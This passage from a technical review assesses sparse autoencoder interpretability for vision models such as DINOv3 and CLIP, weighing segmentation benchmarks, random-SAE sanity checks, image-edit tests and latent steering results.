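| k-means, DINOv3 | 0.508 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 4 |
| PCA, DINOv3 | 0.288 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 12 |
| SemiNMF, DINOv3 | 0.298 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 12 |
| ReLU SAE, DINOv3 | 0.166 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 40 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE, DINOv3 | 0.207 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 87 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE, Perception Encoder | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.557 | 14 |

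On DINOv3, the plain ReLU SAE had more than twice the mean average precision of PCA, and the best SAE had more than four times as much. The example images mostly agree with the scores. The best k-means cluster for "person" responded to roads. PCA's component for people often covered only part of the body, and its best component for toilets had no obvious meaning. The SAE found both people and toilets and covered the whole object. SemiNMF also found both, so it may be a better method than its score of 0.088 indicates. Even the best SAE had no good latent for 64 of the 151 classes.

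K-means had a higher purity than either SAE in the table, although a Matryoshka SAE without TopK did slightly better, with 0.808. Purity doesn't penalize a cluster for missing most of a class, which helps k-means. Beattie and colleagues used 16,384 clusters, so the average cluster holds about 0.006% of the patches, and a class that fills 1% of all patches would need about 160 clusters. Sixteen patches from such a small cluster can easily share a label, but no single cluster of that size can contain the whole class. The small clusters probably also explain much of k-means' low average precision, and k-means with fewer clusters might have compared better with the SAEs.

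The comparison with PCA and SemiNMF has a different weakness, which is that the SAE offered 16,384 candidates for each class and the other two methods apparently only 256. A larger pool improves the best match even if the candidates are random. A rough calculation suggests that this effect is too small to explain the result. Among random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the closest to a given target typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with 256 candidates and 0.12 with 16,384. K-means, which also had 16,384 candidates, did worst. But DINOv3's activations don't fill all 1,024 dimensions evenly, so pool size may matter more than the calculation implies. Scoring 16,384 random directions in the same way would have shown how much it matters.

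The SAEs all had 16,384 latents, so the number of latents can't explain the differences among them. Reconstruction can't explain them either. The Matryoshka SAE without TopK used only 6.5 latents per patch and lost more than half of the variation, yet its mean average precision was about 0.32, well above that of the ReLU SAE. Later layers of DINOv3 are harder to reconstruct but gave better matches. With Matryoshka SAEs, mean average precision rose from 0.076 at layer 14 to 0.319 at layer 24, though not steadily. However, layer 22 gave better features than the last layer for telling butterfly subspecies apart.

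The choice of encoder made the largest difference. On Perception Encoder, which Meta trained with captions, the same kind of SAE had the lowest reconstruction error in the table but covered only 14 classes. Beattie and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training like DINOv3's produces activations that are easier to decompose than training with captions does. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two encoders, which differ in more than their training objective. Perception Encoder's developers also report that its best embeddings are not at the output of the network, so another layer might do better. A linear probe on the full patch tokens would show whether the tokens lack the class information or the SAE spreads it across many latents.

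### Fish anatomy and the problem of rare parts

FishVista is a collection of fish images in which people have outlined ten body parts. Beattie and colleagues trained new SAEs on 56,300 fish images and tested them on 4,600 others. This test was easier in one way than the one on ADE20K, because the SAEs tested on ADE20K had been trained on a different kind of photograph.

With 16 active latents per patch, the SAE had a mean average precision of 0.543 and covered seven of the ten fish parts. Individual latents marked out heads, dorsal fins and eyes. This is good evidence that an SAE can find both parts and whole objects without labels. The score is higher than the one for furniture, but a random ordering also scores higher when there are only ten classes, so the difference doesn't show that fish parts are easier to find.

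The SAE did worse on parts that fill few patches. Beattie and colleagues conclude that work on rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or new algorithms. Some of this pattern would appear even if the latents detected rare and common parts equally well, because precision, and therefore average precision, falls as parts become rarer. For example, a latent might be active on 90% of the patches that show a part and on 1% of all other patches. The part would then appear in 91% of the latent's active patches if it fills 10% of all patches, but in only 8% if it fills 0.1%.

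So the result doesn't prove that training neglected the rare parts, although Peng and colleagues' theorem that the most common factors are recovered first is a separate reason to expect it did. The cause makes little difference to a biologist looking through a latent's active patches, because most of those patches would show something other than the rare part.

### Whether latents follow a taxonomy

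ADE20K's classes are a flat list, but WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a hierarchy. It places "Pembroke corgi" under "corgi", and "corgi" under "dog". ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet, so researchers can check whether a latent responds to a whole category such as "dog".

Olson and colleagues ran this check on DINOv2's class tokens. For each latent, they listed the set $C$ of ImageNet classes on which it was active. They then found $h$, the smallest WordNet category that contains every class in $C$, and computed

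$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of classes in } C}{\text{number of ImageNet classes in } h}$$

For example, ImageNet has two whale classes, grey whale and killer whale. A latent that is active on both and on nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it is also active on teapots, the smallest category that contains all three classes is something like "physical object", which includes nearly all of ImageNet, so coverage drops to about 0.003.

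| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's own coordinates | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The latents clearly did better than random directions, but only 479 of them, about one in a thousand, passed the test.

That share is so low partly because the count includes all 40 layers. A companion paper, *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), found that DINOv2's class token holds almost no information about the image in early layers, so there was little for SAEs trained on those layers to extract. At layer 24, most latents were active either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. A rare exception was active on seven species of bird, with a coverage of 0.119. Even at layer 36, only 90 of 12,288 latents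 (0.7%) exactly matched a category of two or more classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays.

The test is also strict, since one stray class can ruin a latent's score, as the teapots did. A latent for stripes would be active on zebras, tigers and some clothes, so it would score close to zero despite being easy to understand. A low score therefore shows only that a latent doesn't stand for a whole WordNet category, not that it is meaningless.

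The count of 479 may be too high for other reasons. A latent that is active on only one class automatically has a coverage of 1, so some of the 479 may qualify trivially. Latents in different layers may also represent the same category. The zero for DINOv2's own coordinates is weaker evidence than it seems. The test counts the classes on which a feature is active, which favours sparse latents because they are exactly zero on most images, whereas dense coordinates have no natural "off" state.

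### A score for monosemanticity

A test that relies on labels can only cover what someone has labelled. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that needs no labels and measures whether the images that activate a latent look alike.

A separate image encoder turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. For a given latent, they rescale its activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, giving each image a weight $a_n$. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the latent:

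$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

(The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A latent that is active on few images could then never score near 1, as many did, so the version here is presumably the one they computed.)

To test whether the score agrees with human judgement, they recruited 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed two grids, each containing the 16 images that most activated one neuron or latent, and people chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each of the 1,000 pairs received three answers, and the majority answer agreed with the score on 79% of pairs. Agreement was 56%, barely better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score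 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for human judgement when differences are large.

Pach and colleagues then scored SAEs trained on CLIP's class tokens, using DINOv2 as the separate encoder. CLIP's coordinates averaged 0.0135, while SAE latents averaged between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the SAE. Even when an SAE had no more latents than CLIP has coordinates, about 90% of its latents scored higher than the coordinates did.

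This comparison is biased toward SAEs. If parrots appear in 1% of images, a dense coordinate could equal 1 on all of those images and 0.5 on almost all the others. Its top images would all show parrots, and it would work as a parrot detector. But nearly all image pairs contain no parrots, and each of those pairs has a weight of 0.25. If pairs of parrot images have a similarity of 0.9 and other pairs average 0.01, the coordinate scores only 0.01. Subtracting 0.5 from every value, as an SAE's threshold might, would raise its score to 0.9.

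The scores for CLIP's own coordinates seem to show this effect. They barely vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, which suggests they mostly reflect how similar two arbitrary images are. The user study included some of these coordinates, but the published agreement rates combine them with SAE latents. The blind ratings described earlier are better evidence, and they favoured latents over raw neurons.

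The score is more useful for comparing SAEs with each other. Matryoshka SAEs usually had somewhat higher averages than BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of latents, but slightly worse reconstruction. Sparser codes also scored higher. In one series, reducing the number of active latents from 50 to 1 raised the average from 0.07 to 0.37, while the share of variation that the SAE reconstructed fell from 75% to 31%.

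The best latent in each SAE scored higher as dictionaries grew, reaching 1.00 in the largest. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the best of 65,536 latents will usually beat the best of 1,024, and a latent active on only two nearly identical images would also score about 1.00. In the last layer of CLIP, the average score for Matryoshka SAEs peaked at 0.23 with four times as many latents as coordinates and fell to 0.13 with 64 times as many.

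Pach and colleagues also compared a Matryoshka SAE with biological taxonomy, using iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. They matched the sizes of its five groups of latents to the number of taxa at each level from kingdom to family. Later groups tended to respond to more closely related species, although the first group, with only three latents, did not fit this trend. Average monosemanticity rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last.

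### SAEs with random parts

All of these results would mean less if an SAE could get similar scores without learning anything. In language models, it sometimes nearly can. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some of their parts held at or near random values. They used three versions:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
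- The soft-frozen decoder may change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, while the thresholds and the decoder train.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four kinds of test. For interpretability, a language model described a latent from the passages that activate it, and a second model used the description to predict which other passages would activate it. For sparse probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from a single latent. For causal editing, they swapped latents to try to change one fact in the model's answer without changing others.

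| Test | Fully trained SAE | Best partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. I think the conclusion is right, but the table makes the random SAEs look more random than they were.

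For each test, the table reports the best result from the three versions, and no single version did this well on every test. The figures for variation explained, interpretability and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on sparse probing with the same type of SAE.

"Soft-frozen" also leaves a lot of room to learn. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, its final direction can be

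$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can therefore give a latent a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature it likes to represent, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64. These are small losses, so the extra freedom accounts for only part of the result.

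More importantly, interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder trained normally in both decoder versions. The frozen encoder is therefore the proper control for these two tests, and it did noticeably worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Its sparse probing accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing, so random encoder directions kept about three fifths of the advantage over chance. They probably did this well because, among 73,728 latents, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

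Training helped less than most people would have guessed, but most of the differences were statistically significant, even with only three training runs of each SAE. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on sparse probing in 21 of them and on causal editing in 20.

An interpretable activation pattern is poor evidence that a latent's decoder direction is one of the vision model's own, because latents with random directions can have interpretable patterns too. Any test that picks the best latent for each label, as the ADE20K test did, can also find matches by chance. Beattie and colleagues did not compare against a random SAE. Olson and colleagues did compare against random directions, which resemble a frozen encoder, and the trained latents won by 479 to 6.

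In their one comparison on a vision model, Korznikov and colleagues displayed images that activated rarely active latents from SAEs trained on four layers of CLIP and from untrained SAEs of the same shape. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and trained latents were not always sharply different from untrained ones. This is not encouraging, but it is only an impression because they gave no scores.

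### Recovering features that are known in advance

Random controls can show that a test is too easy, but checking whether an SAE has found the right features requires data whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active per vector. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and average sparsity, then counted how many true directions it recovered.

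When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a matching BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

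This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, but weaker evidence about how many features a vision SAE gets right, because the synthetic features interfere with each other unusually strongly. With 20 equally strong features active in 100 dimensions, the interference on an absent feature's score is typically about 45% of an active feature's strength, compared with about 25% for 64 features in DINOv3's 1,024 dimensions. But the synthetic features were also independent of each other and combined exactly as SAEs assume, and neither is likely to be true of photographs.

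TopK's success suggests that a strict limit on active latents helps, and TopK also did best on a second synthetic benchmark with correlated features. But on Gemma-2-2B, partly random TopK SAEs came about as close to their trained versions as partly random SAEs of other types did, so Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the advantage is specific to synthetic data. Beattie and colleagues' best SAE combined TopK with Matryoshka training, a combination these experiments did not test directly.

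### How far to trust the benchmarks

A test can also mislead because it is noisy or rewards the wrong thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for language-model SAEs. Chanin repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and, where possible, compared them with the true quality of SAEs trained on synthetic data.

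Two tests failed badly, both of which measure how well switching off latents removes a concept. At some settings their scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Sparse probing did better on synthetic data, where SAEs with higher probing scores generally had decoder directions closer to the true features. The rank correlation was 0.70 when probes used a single latent to detect a single feature. The most reliable version used 113 datasets instead of the usual five. But probing becomes less informative when scores are near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected individual features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between decoder directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

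Chanin's figures also help interpret the random controls. On an SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, single runs of one-latent probing had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between trained and partly random SAEs is slightly smaller, at 0.03, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which lowers the threshold. The threshold for interpretability was 0.016, so the 0.03 gap on that test is probably real.

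All of this evidence comes from language models, and nobody seems to have done a similar audit for vision. The ADE20K test resembles one-latent probing, which is mildly reassuring, but Beattie and colleagues report only one score for each method, with no spread across training runs. Chanin found that different tests agreed moderately on how to rank very different SAEs (an average rank correlation of 0.44) and hardly at all on how to rank similar ones (0.08). The gap in mean average precision between 0.224 and 0.389 is unlikely to be noise, but the gap in purity between k-means (0.795) and the best SAE (0.788) could easily be noise.

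## Whether latents respond to, and act on, the aspect they seem to represent

Suppose a collection contains 200 photographs of water birds and 800 of land birds. Water is visible in 180 of the water bird photographs and 20 of the land bird photographs. A latent that detects water and ignores birds would be active on 200 photographs, 180 of which show water birds. Its precision and recall for "water bird" would both be 0.9, an excellent match, and most of its top images would show ducks and gulls.

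Two kinds of experiment can catch a mislabelled latent. The first edits the image to test what the latent responds to. If someone removes the duck from a picture of a pond and the latent stays active, it wasn't detecting the duck. The second edits the latent to test how it affects the model, for example by switching it off and checking whether the model still answers "water bird". The two can give conflicting results. If the vision model uses water as a cue for water birds, switching off a latent that detects water will change the model's answer, which would seem to confirm the wrong label.

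### Photographs that differ in one thing

The easiest alternative to editing an image is to choose contrasting photographs. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP latent that was active on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 latent was also active on Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Because photographs chosen by hand differ in many ways at once, they can rule out a label more easily than they can confirm one.

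In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built two collections of image pairs with Flux2, a model that edits images according to instructions. The two images in each pair are meant to differ in exactly one respect.

synCUB is built from CUB, a set of bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. Flux2 edited a photograph to give the bird a new attribute, such as a spotted breast, using a second photograph that showed the attribute. It was instructed to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. The final set has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes.

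Each pair in synCOCO consists of an everyday scene from the COCO dataset and a copy with every instance of one kind of object, such as umbrellas, removed. No objects were added, because a car inserted into a dining room would look unlike anything in the training data. The 2,534 pairs, selected from 9,000 candidates, cover 79 of COCO's 80 object categories.

The edits are not perfect. People inspected every pair in synCOCO, but only about half of those in synCUB, the ones an automatic classifier had flagged. When reviewers later checked a sample without knowing which pairs had been flagged, they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged synCUB pairs, so up to a tenth of the bird pairs may contain a bad edit.

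### Matching a group of latents to one concept

Before testing whether a latent responds to an attribute, one has to decide which latent should. Choosing the single best match is unfair to an SAE that has split the attribute among several latents. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each attribute to a small group, using a procedure they call fully-binary matching pursuit. It treats every latent as either on or off:

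1. Find the latent that best matches the images with the attribute, using a score that gives precision more weight than recall.
2. Cross off the images on which that latent is active.
3. Find the latent that best matches the images that remain, and add it to the group.
4. Stop after three latents, or earlier if a new one no longer improves the group's F1 score.

A group of latents counts as active when any one of them is active. For example, suppose ten images show a striped belly. One latent is active on five of them and on nothing else, so its F1 score is 0.67. A second is active on four of the other five and on one image without stripes. The group is therefore active on nine of the ten images, with one false positive, which raises F1 to 0.9.

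Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary produces more matches by chance.

### Scoring the response to an edit

Their perturbation score, TAPAScore, measures whether the matched groups switch on and off when they should. Let $b_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active on the original image and 0 if it isn't, and let $b_i'$ be the same for the edited image. An edit to a bird adds one attribute, whose matched latents are $I_{\text{add}}$, and removes another, whose matched latents are $I_{\text{rem}}$. The responses are

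$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} b_i' - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} b_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} b_i' - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} b_i$$

Averaging these over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and the score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Consider four edits that change a bird's belly from solid to striped.

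| | "Striped" group, before and after | "Solid" group, before and after | $\delta_{\text{add}}$ | $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 | off, on | on, off | 1 | -1 |
| Bird 2 | off, on | on, on | 1 | 0 |
| Bird 3 | on, on | on, off | 0 | -1 |
| Bird 4 | off, off | on, on | 0 | 0 |

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5 and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is -0.5, so the score is 1 out of a possible 2. In synCOCO, where edits only remove objects, the highest possible score is 1. The water latent would score 0 on an edit that removes a duck but keeps the pond, because it is active before and after the edit.

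A latent can score low because it responds to the wrong thing or because it misses the right thing. If it was inactive on the original image because it didn't detect the duck, removing the duck can't switch it off, so the pair scores 0. The score also ignores activation strength, so a latent that drops to a hundredth of its former strength counts as unchanged. Klotz and colleagues ignore strength deliberately, because they don't want to reward a latent that represents different concepts at different strengths. A matching method that did use strength produced groups that responded less well to the edits.

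### What the image edits found

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE on class tokens from CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 latents. They first checked whether each measure differed between trained and untrained SAEs. TAPAScore fell almost to zero for the untrained SAE, and the matching score also dropped clearly.

Earlier measures were worse at distinguishing the trained SAE from the untrained one. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, barely differed between them. Another score, which trains a predictor to link latents to attributes, separated them on COCO but not on the bird photographs. A third, which measures whether images that are close together in the embedding stay close in the SAE's code, was higher for the untrained SAE. This counts less against the measure than it might seem to, because it is meant to detect only whether distances are preserved, and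 random projections preserve them quite well. A completely untrained SAE is also a weaker baseline than the partly random ones that Korznikov and colleagues tested on language models.

The effect of dictionary size depended on the type of SAE. These are the results for CLIP:

| Type of SAE | Size with the best match, birds | Response to edits, birds | Response to edits, everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
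| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls in the largest dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | 512 | follows the match | falls in the largest dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | 256 | follows the match | rises until 2,048, but lower overall |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

TopK on birds shows most clearly that latents can match the labels better while responding worse to edits, which happened as its dictionary grew to 2,048. A likely reason is that a large dictionary has room for latents that respond to particular species. If every bird of one species has a striped belly, a latent for that species will match "striped belly" well, but it won't switch on when someone paints stripes on a bird of another species.

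Across all SAEs trained on CLIP, better matches correlated with better responses on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for matched groups and negative for single latents. The decline in large dictionaries was milder for DINOv2, and its Matryoshka SAEs responded best to bird edits at the largest dictionary sizes.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but their results provide little evidence about the SAEs described earlier, which had 16,384 latents or more. CLIP's class token has about a thousand dimensions, so most of the dictionaries they tested weren't overcomplete for CLIP. CUB also provides only about 6,000 class tokens for training, one per photograph. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on CUB, reconstruction error on test images rose as the dictionary grew, which is a sign of overfitting. Overfitting can't fully explain why larger dictionaries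 responded less to edits, though, because on COCO the response declined even as reconstruction kept improving.

To set an upper bound, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute on the full embedding. On the bird attributes, every type of SAE trained on CLIP matched the labels much less well than the probes did. The probes had an advantage because they were trained with labels and could use every coordinate. The gap still shows that CLIP's embedding contains a good deal of information about these attributes that no small group of latents captures.

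Individual failures were often similar to the water latent's. The top four images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball. Latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, including ones that were orange underneath. None of the top four images for "purple underparts", which very few birds have, showed the attribute.

An edit should also leave unrelated latents unchanged. When an edit did not alter an attribute, the group of latents matched to that attribute still switched on or off in 21% of cases in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this low. Some of the switches are probably legitimate, since "yellow head" and "yellow throat" can share a latent for yellow, but 21% is high if the aim is to measure one attribute independently of the others.

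### Where a latent is active and what activates it

People usually name a latent by looking at the images and patches where it is most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a CLIP latent's activation on each patch as a soft mask to highlight the part of the image it supposedly represents. But attention mixes information across the whole image, so content elsewhere in the image can cause a patch's activation.

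Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, used attribution methods to trace a latent's activation back through the network and estimate how much each image patch contributed to it. One CLIP latent, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the patches that contributed most showed spilled pills. The latent responded only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch might have concluded that the latent represents floors.

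To check the attributions, Han and colleagues added patches of the original image to a blank one, starting with those that seemed to contribute most to the latent's activation. This restored the activation faster than starting with the patches where the latent was most active. The difference was large overall but modest for latents whose activation was in the same place as its cause. A mostly blank image is unlike a photograph, so the test is better for comparing the two orderings than for showing how the latent normally behaves.

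Han and colleagues checked how common latents like "Despair" are by reviewing the first 100 latents in each layer by eye. Mismatches between where a latent activates and what causes the activation were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The judgements were subjective, and the sample may not be typical because these were Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first latents are normally the most general.

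Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested for the same problem without attribution methods. They took two crops of an image, one shifted diagonally from the other by a single patch. Where the crops overlap, the patches have identical pixels and differ only in their position and surroundings. A latent that responds to what is in a patch should therefore be active on the same patches in both crops. They measured how far each latent's activation had to move to turn one crop's activation map into the other's. For many CLIP latents the activation stayed in place, but for a distinct set it moved a long way.

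The movement is probably related to outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually large activations that CLIP seems to use to store information about the whole image. In the smallest CLIP model tested, the class token's attention to outlier tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths after the one-patch shift, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other patches. If a latent represents a property of the whole image, the patch where it is active can be almost arbitrary.

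Top images therefore remain useful evidence about what a latent responds to, because the cause must be somewhere in the image, but it may not be in the highlighted patch. Similarly, the ADE20K results don't establish whether a latent that is active on toilets is activated by the toilet's own pixels or by the bathroom around it, since it could find toilets in new photographs either way. This problem may affect DINOv3 less than CLIP, because DINOv3 can store information about the whole image in its register tokens rather than its patch tokens.

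### Editing a latent and watching the output

The standard way to edit a latent is to change its activation, decode the result, and pass it to the rest of the model. Decoding alone would also discard everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, so Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back. If latent $i$ changes from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, the edited activation is

$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

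The edit moves the activation along one decoder direction and leaves everything else alone.

Suppressing a CLIP latent that seemed to represent blue feathers changed a classifier's answer for one photograph from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When a DINOv2 "sand" latent was suppressed on every patch of a beach scene, a linear probe trained to label regions labeled the sand "earth, ground" or "water". Its labels for the rest of the scene hardly changed.

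These examples are striking, but they don't show how often such edits work, because a person found the latents by exploring images interactively. The sand edit also partly tests the probe. It shows that an SAE trained without labels found a direction close to the one that a probe trained with labels relies on for sand.

Edits to individual patches seem to work better on DINOv2 than on CLIP. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed a "chocolate" direction from the patches that showed a girl's cookie. A model that describes images from DINOv2's activations then wrote that she was eating a sandwich. With CLIP, editing selected patches often had no effect. Editing all patches did have an effect, but an attempt to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog produced a description of a person in a blue jacket by a fence. This would be expected if CLIP doesn't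 keep information about an object on the patches that show it.

Li's comparison of matched latents showed that the result of an edit can also depend on which training run produced the SAE. No pair agreed when the second SAE's decoder directions stayed random, so agreement on a specific effect is much harder to get by chance than a good benchmark score. Li could nearly always predict whether a pair would agree by comparing what the two latents add to the edited layer, which is a quick check for anyone who plans to rely on an edit.

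### How many latents can steer CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured the effect of latent edits on a larger scale. They set one latent at a time to a very high value on every patch and asked CLIP to choose among 5,000 words for the image. If $P_j(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $j$ before the edit and $\tilde{P}_j(v)$ the probability after it, the latent's steerability over $N$ images is

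$$S = \sum_{v} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(\tilde{P}_j(v) - P_j(v)\right)^2$$

Steerability is about 1 if the edit moves all the probability to one word, and about $1/n$ if it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words. Joseph and colleagues call a latent steerable if its score is above 0.1, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than about ten words.

In CLIP's deeper layers, 10 to 15% of latents were steerable, as was a similar share of CLIP's own coordinates. In a sample of 12,000 latents from the last layer, 1,322 were steerable, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon".

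Joseph and colleagues emphasise that latents gave access to more than ten times as many concepts as CLIP's coordinates did. In a sample of a quarter of each, the latents reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and the coordinates reached about 50. But the sample contained about 12,000 latents and only 192 of the 768 coordinates. The latents reached 11 times as many words with 64 times as many directions, so the average coordinate reached more words than the average latent. Steering with 12,000 random directions would show how much of the latents' advantage comes from their number.

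Steerability also doesn't measure whether a latent acts on the aspect it seems to represent. A latent that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can score well, as Joseph and colleagues point out, while one that promotes "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" can score poorly, even though these concepts are clearly related. The edit also applies a value far above normal to every patch at once, so its effects may differ from the latent's effects on ordinary photographs.

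### Suppressing a misleading cue

A stricter test is whether removing latents for a misleading cue makes the model more accurate. Joseph and colleagues tested this on two standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to say whether a bird is a water bird, and the misleading cue is the land or water background. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities as male or female, and the misleading cue is blond hair.

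They selected latents that were more active, on average, on images with the cue than on images without it, and set them to zero. They did the same with CLIP's own coordinates, and also zeroed latents chosen at random. They measured accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds on land. Under the strict condition, they chose how many latents to suppress so that both overall and worst-group accuracy were as high as possible on separate validation images. The relaxed condition allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% in accuracy.

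| Set to zero | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Random latents | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| Selected coordinates | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Selected latents | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

Each figure is for the best layer. Selected latents did best in every column, which is the most direct evidence so far that SAE latents separate factors that CLIP's coordinates mix, but the strict gains are small. CelebA's percentages are multiples of 1/180, so the worst group apparently had 180 images, and the improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% is six images. The latents also had more chances to do well, because Joseph and colleagues tried up to five SAEs per layer but only one set of coordinates.

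The relaxed gain on Waterbirds is too large to dismiss in this way, since suppressing coordinates produced no gain. But CLIP still misclassified nearly two thirds of the worst group. Either the selected latents didn't contain all the information about the background, or CLIP misclassifies these birds for other reasons.

Suppressing latents also helped against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image to fool CLIP. Removing 495 of the 49,152 latents raised accuracy on one set of attacked images from 54% to 79%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points. A defence trained for this purpose reached 83% on the attacked images, and combining the two methods gave 88%.

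Editing a latent can also show that two classes rely on it to different degrees. In *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), a "tower" latent was active on both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made an image classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, presumably because churches have other recognisable features. It also made the classifier slightly better at recognising chainsaws, which would be hard to predict from the images that activate the latent most.

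That side effect may come partly from the method. Flovik weakens the classifier's weight on each coordinate in proportion to the absolute value of the latent's entry there, rather than subtracting the latent's direction. Two latents that point in opposite directions would therefore produce the same edit.

### Turning an edited latent back into an image

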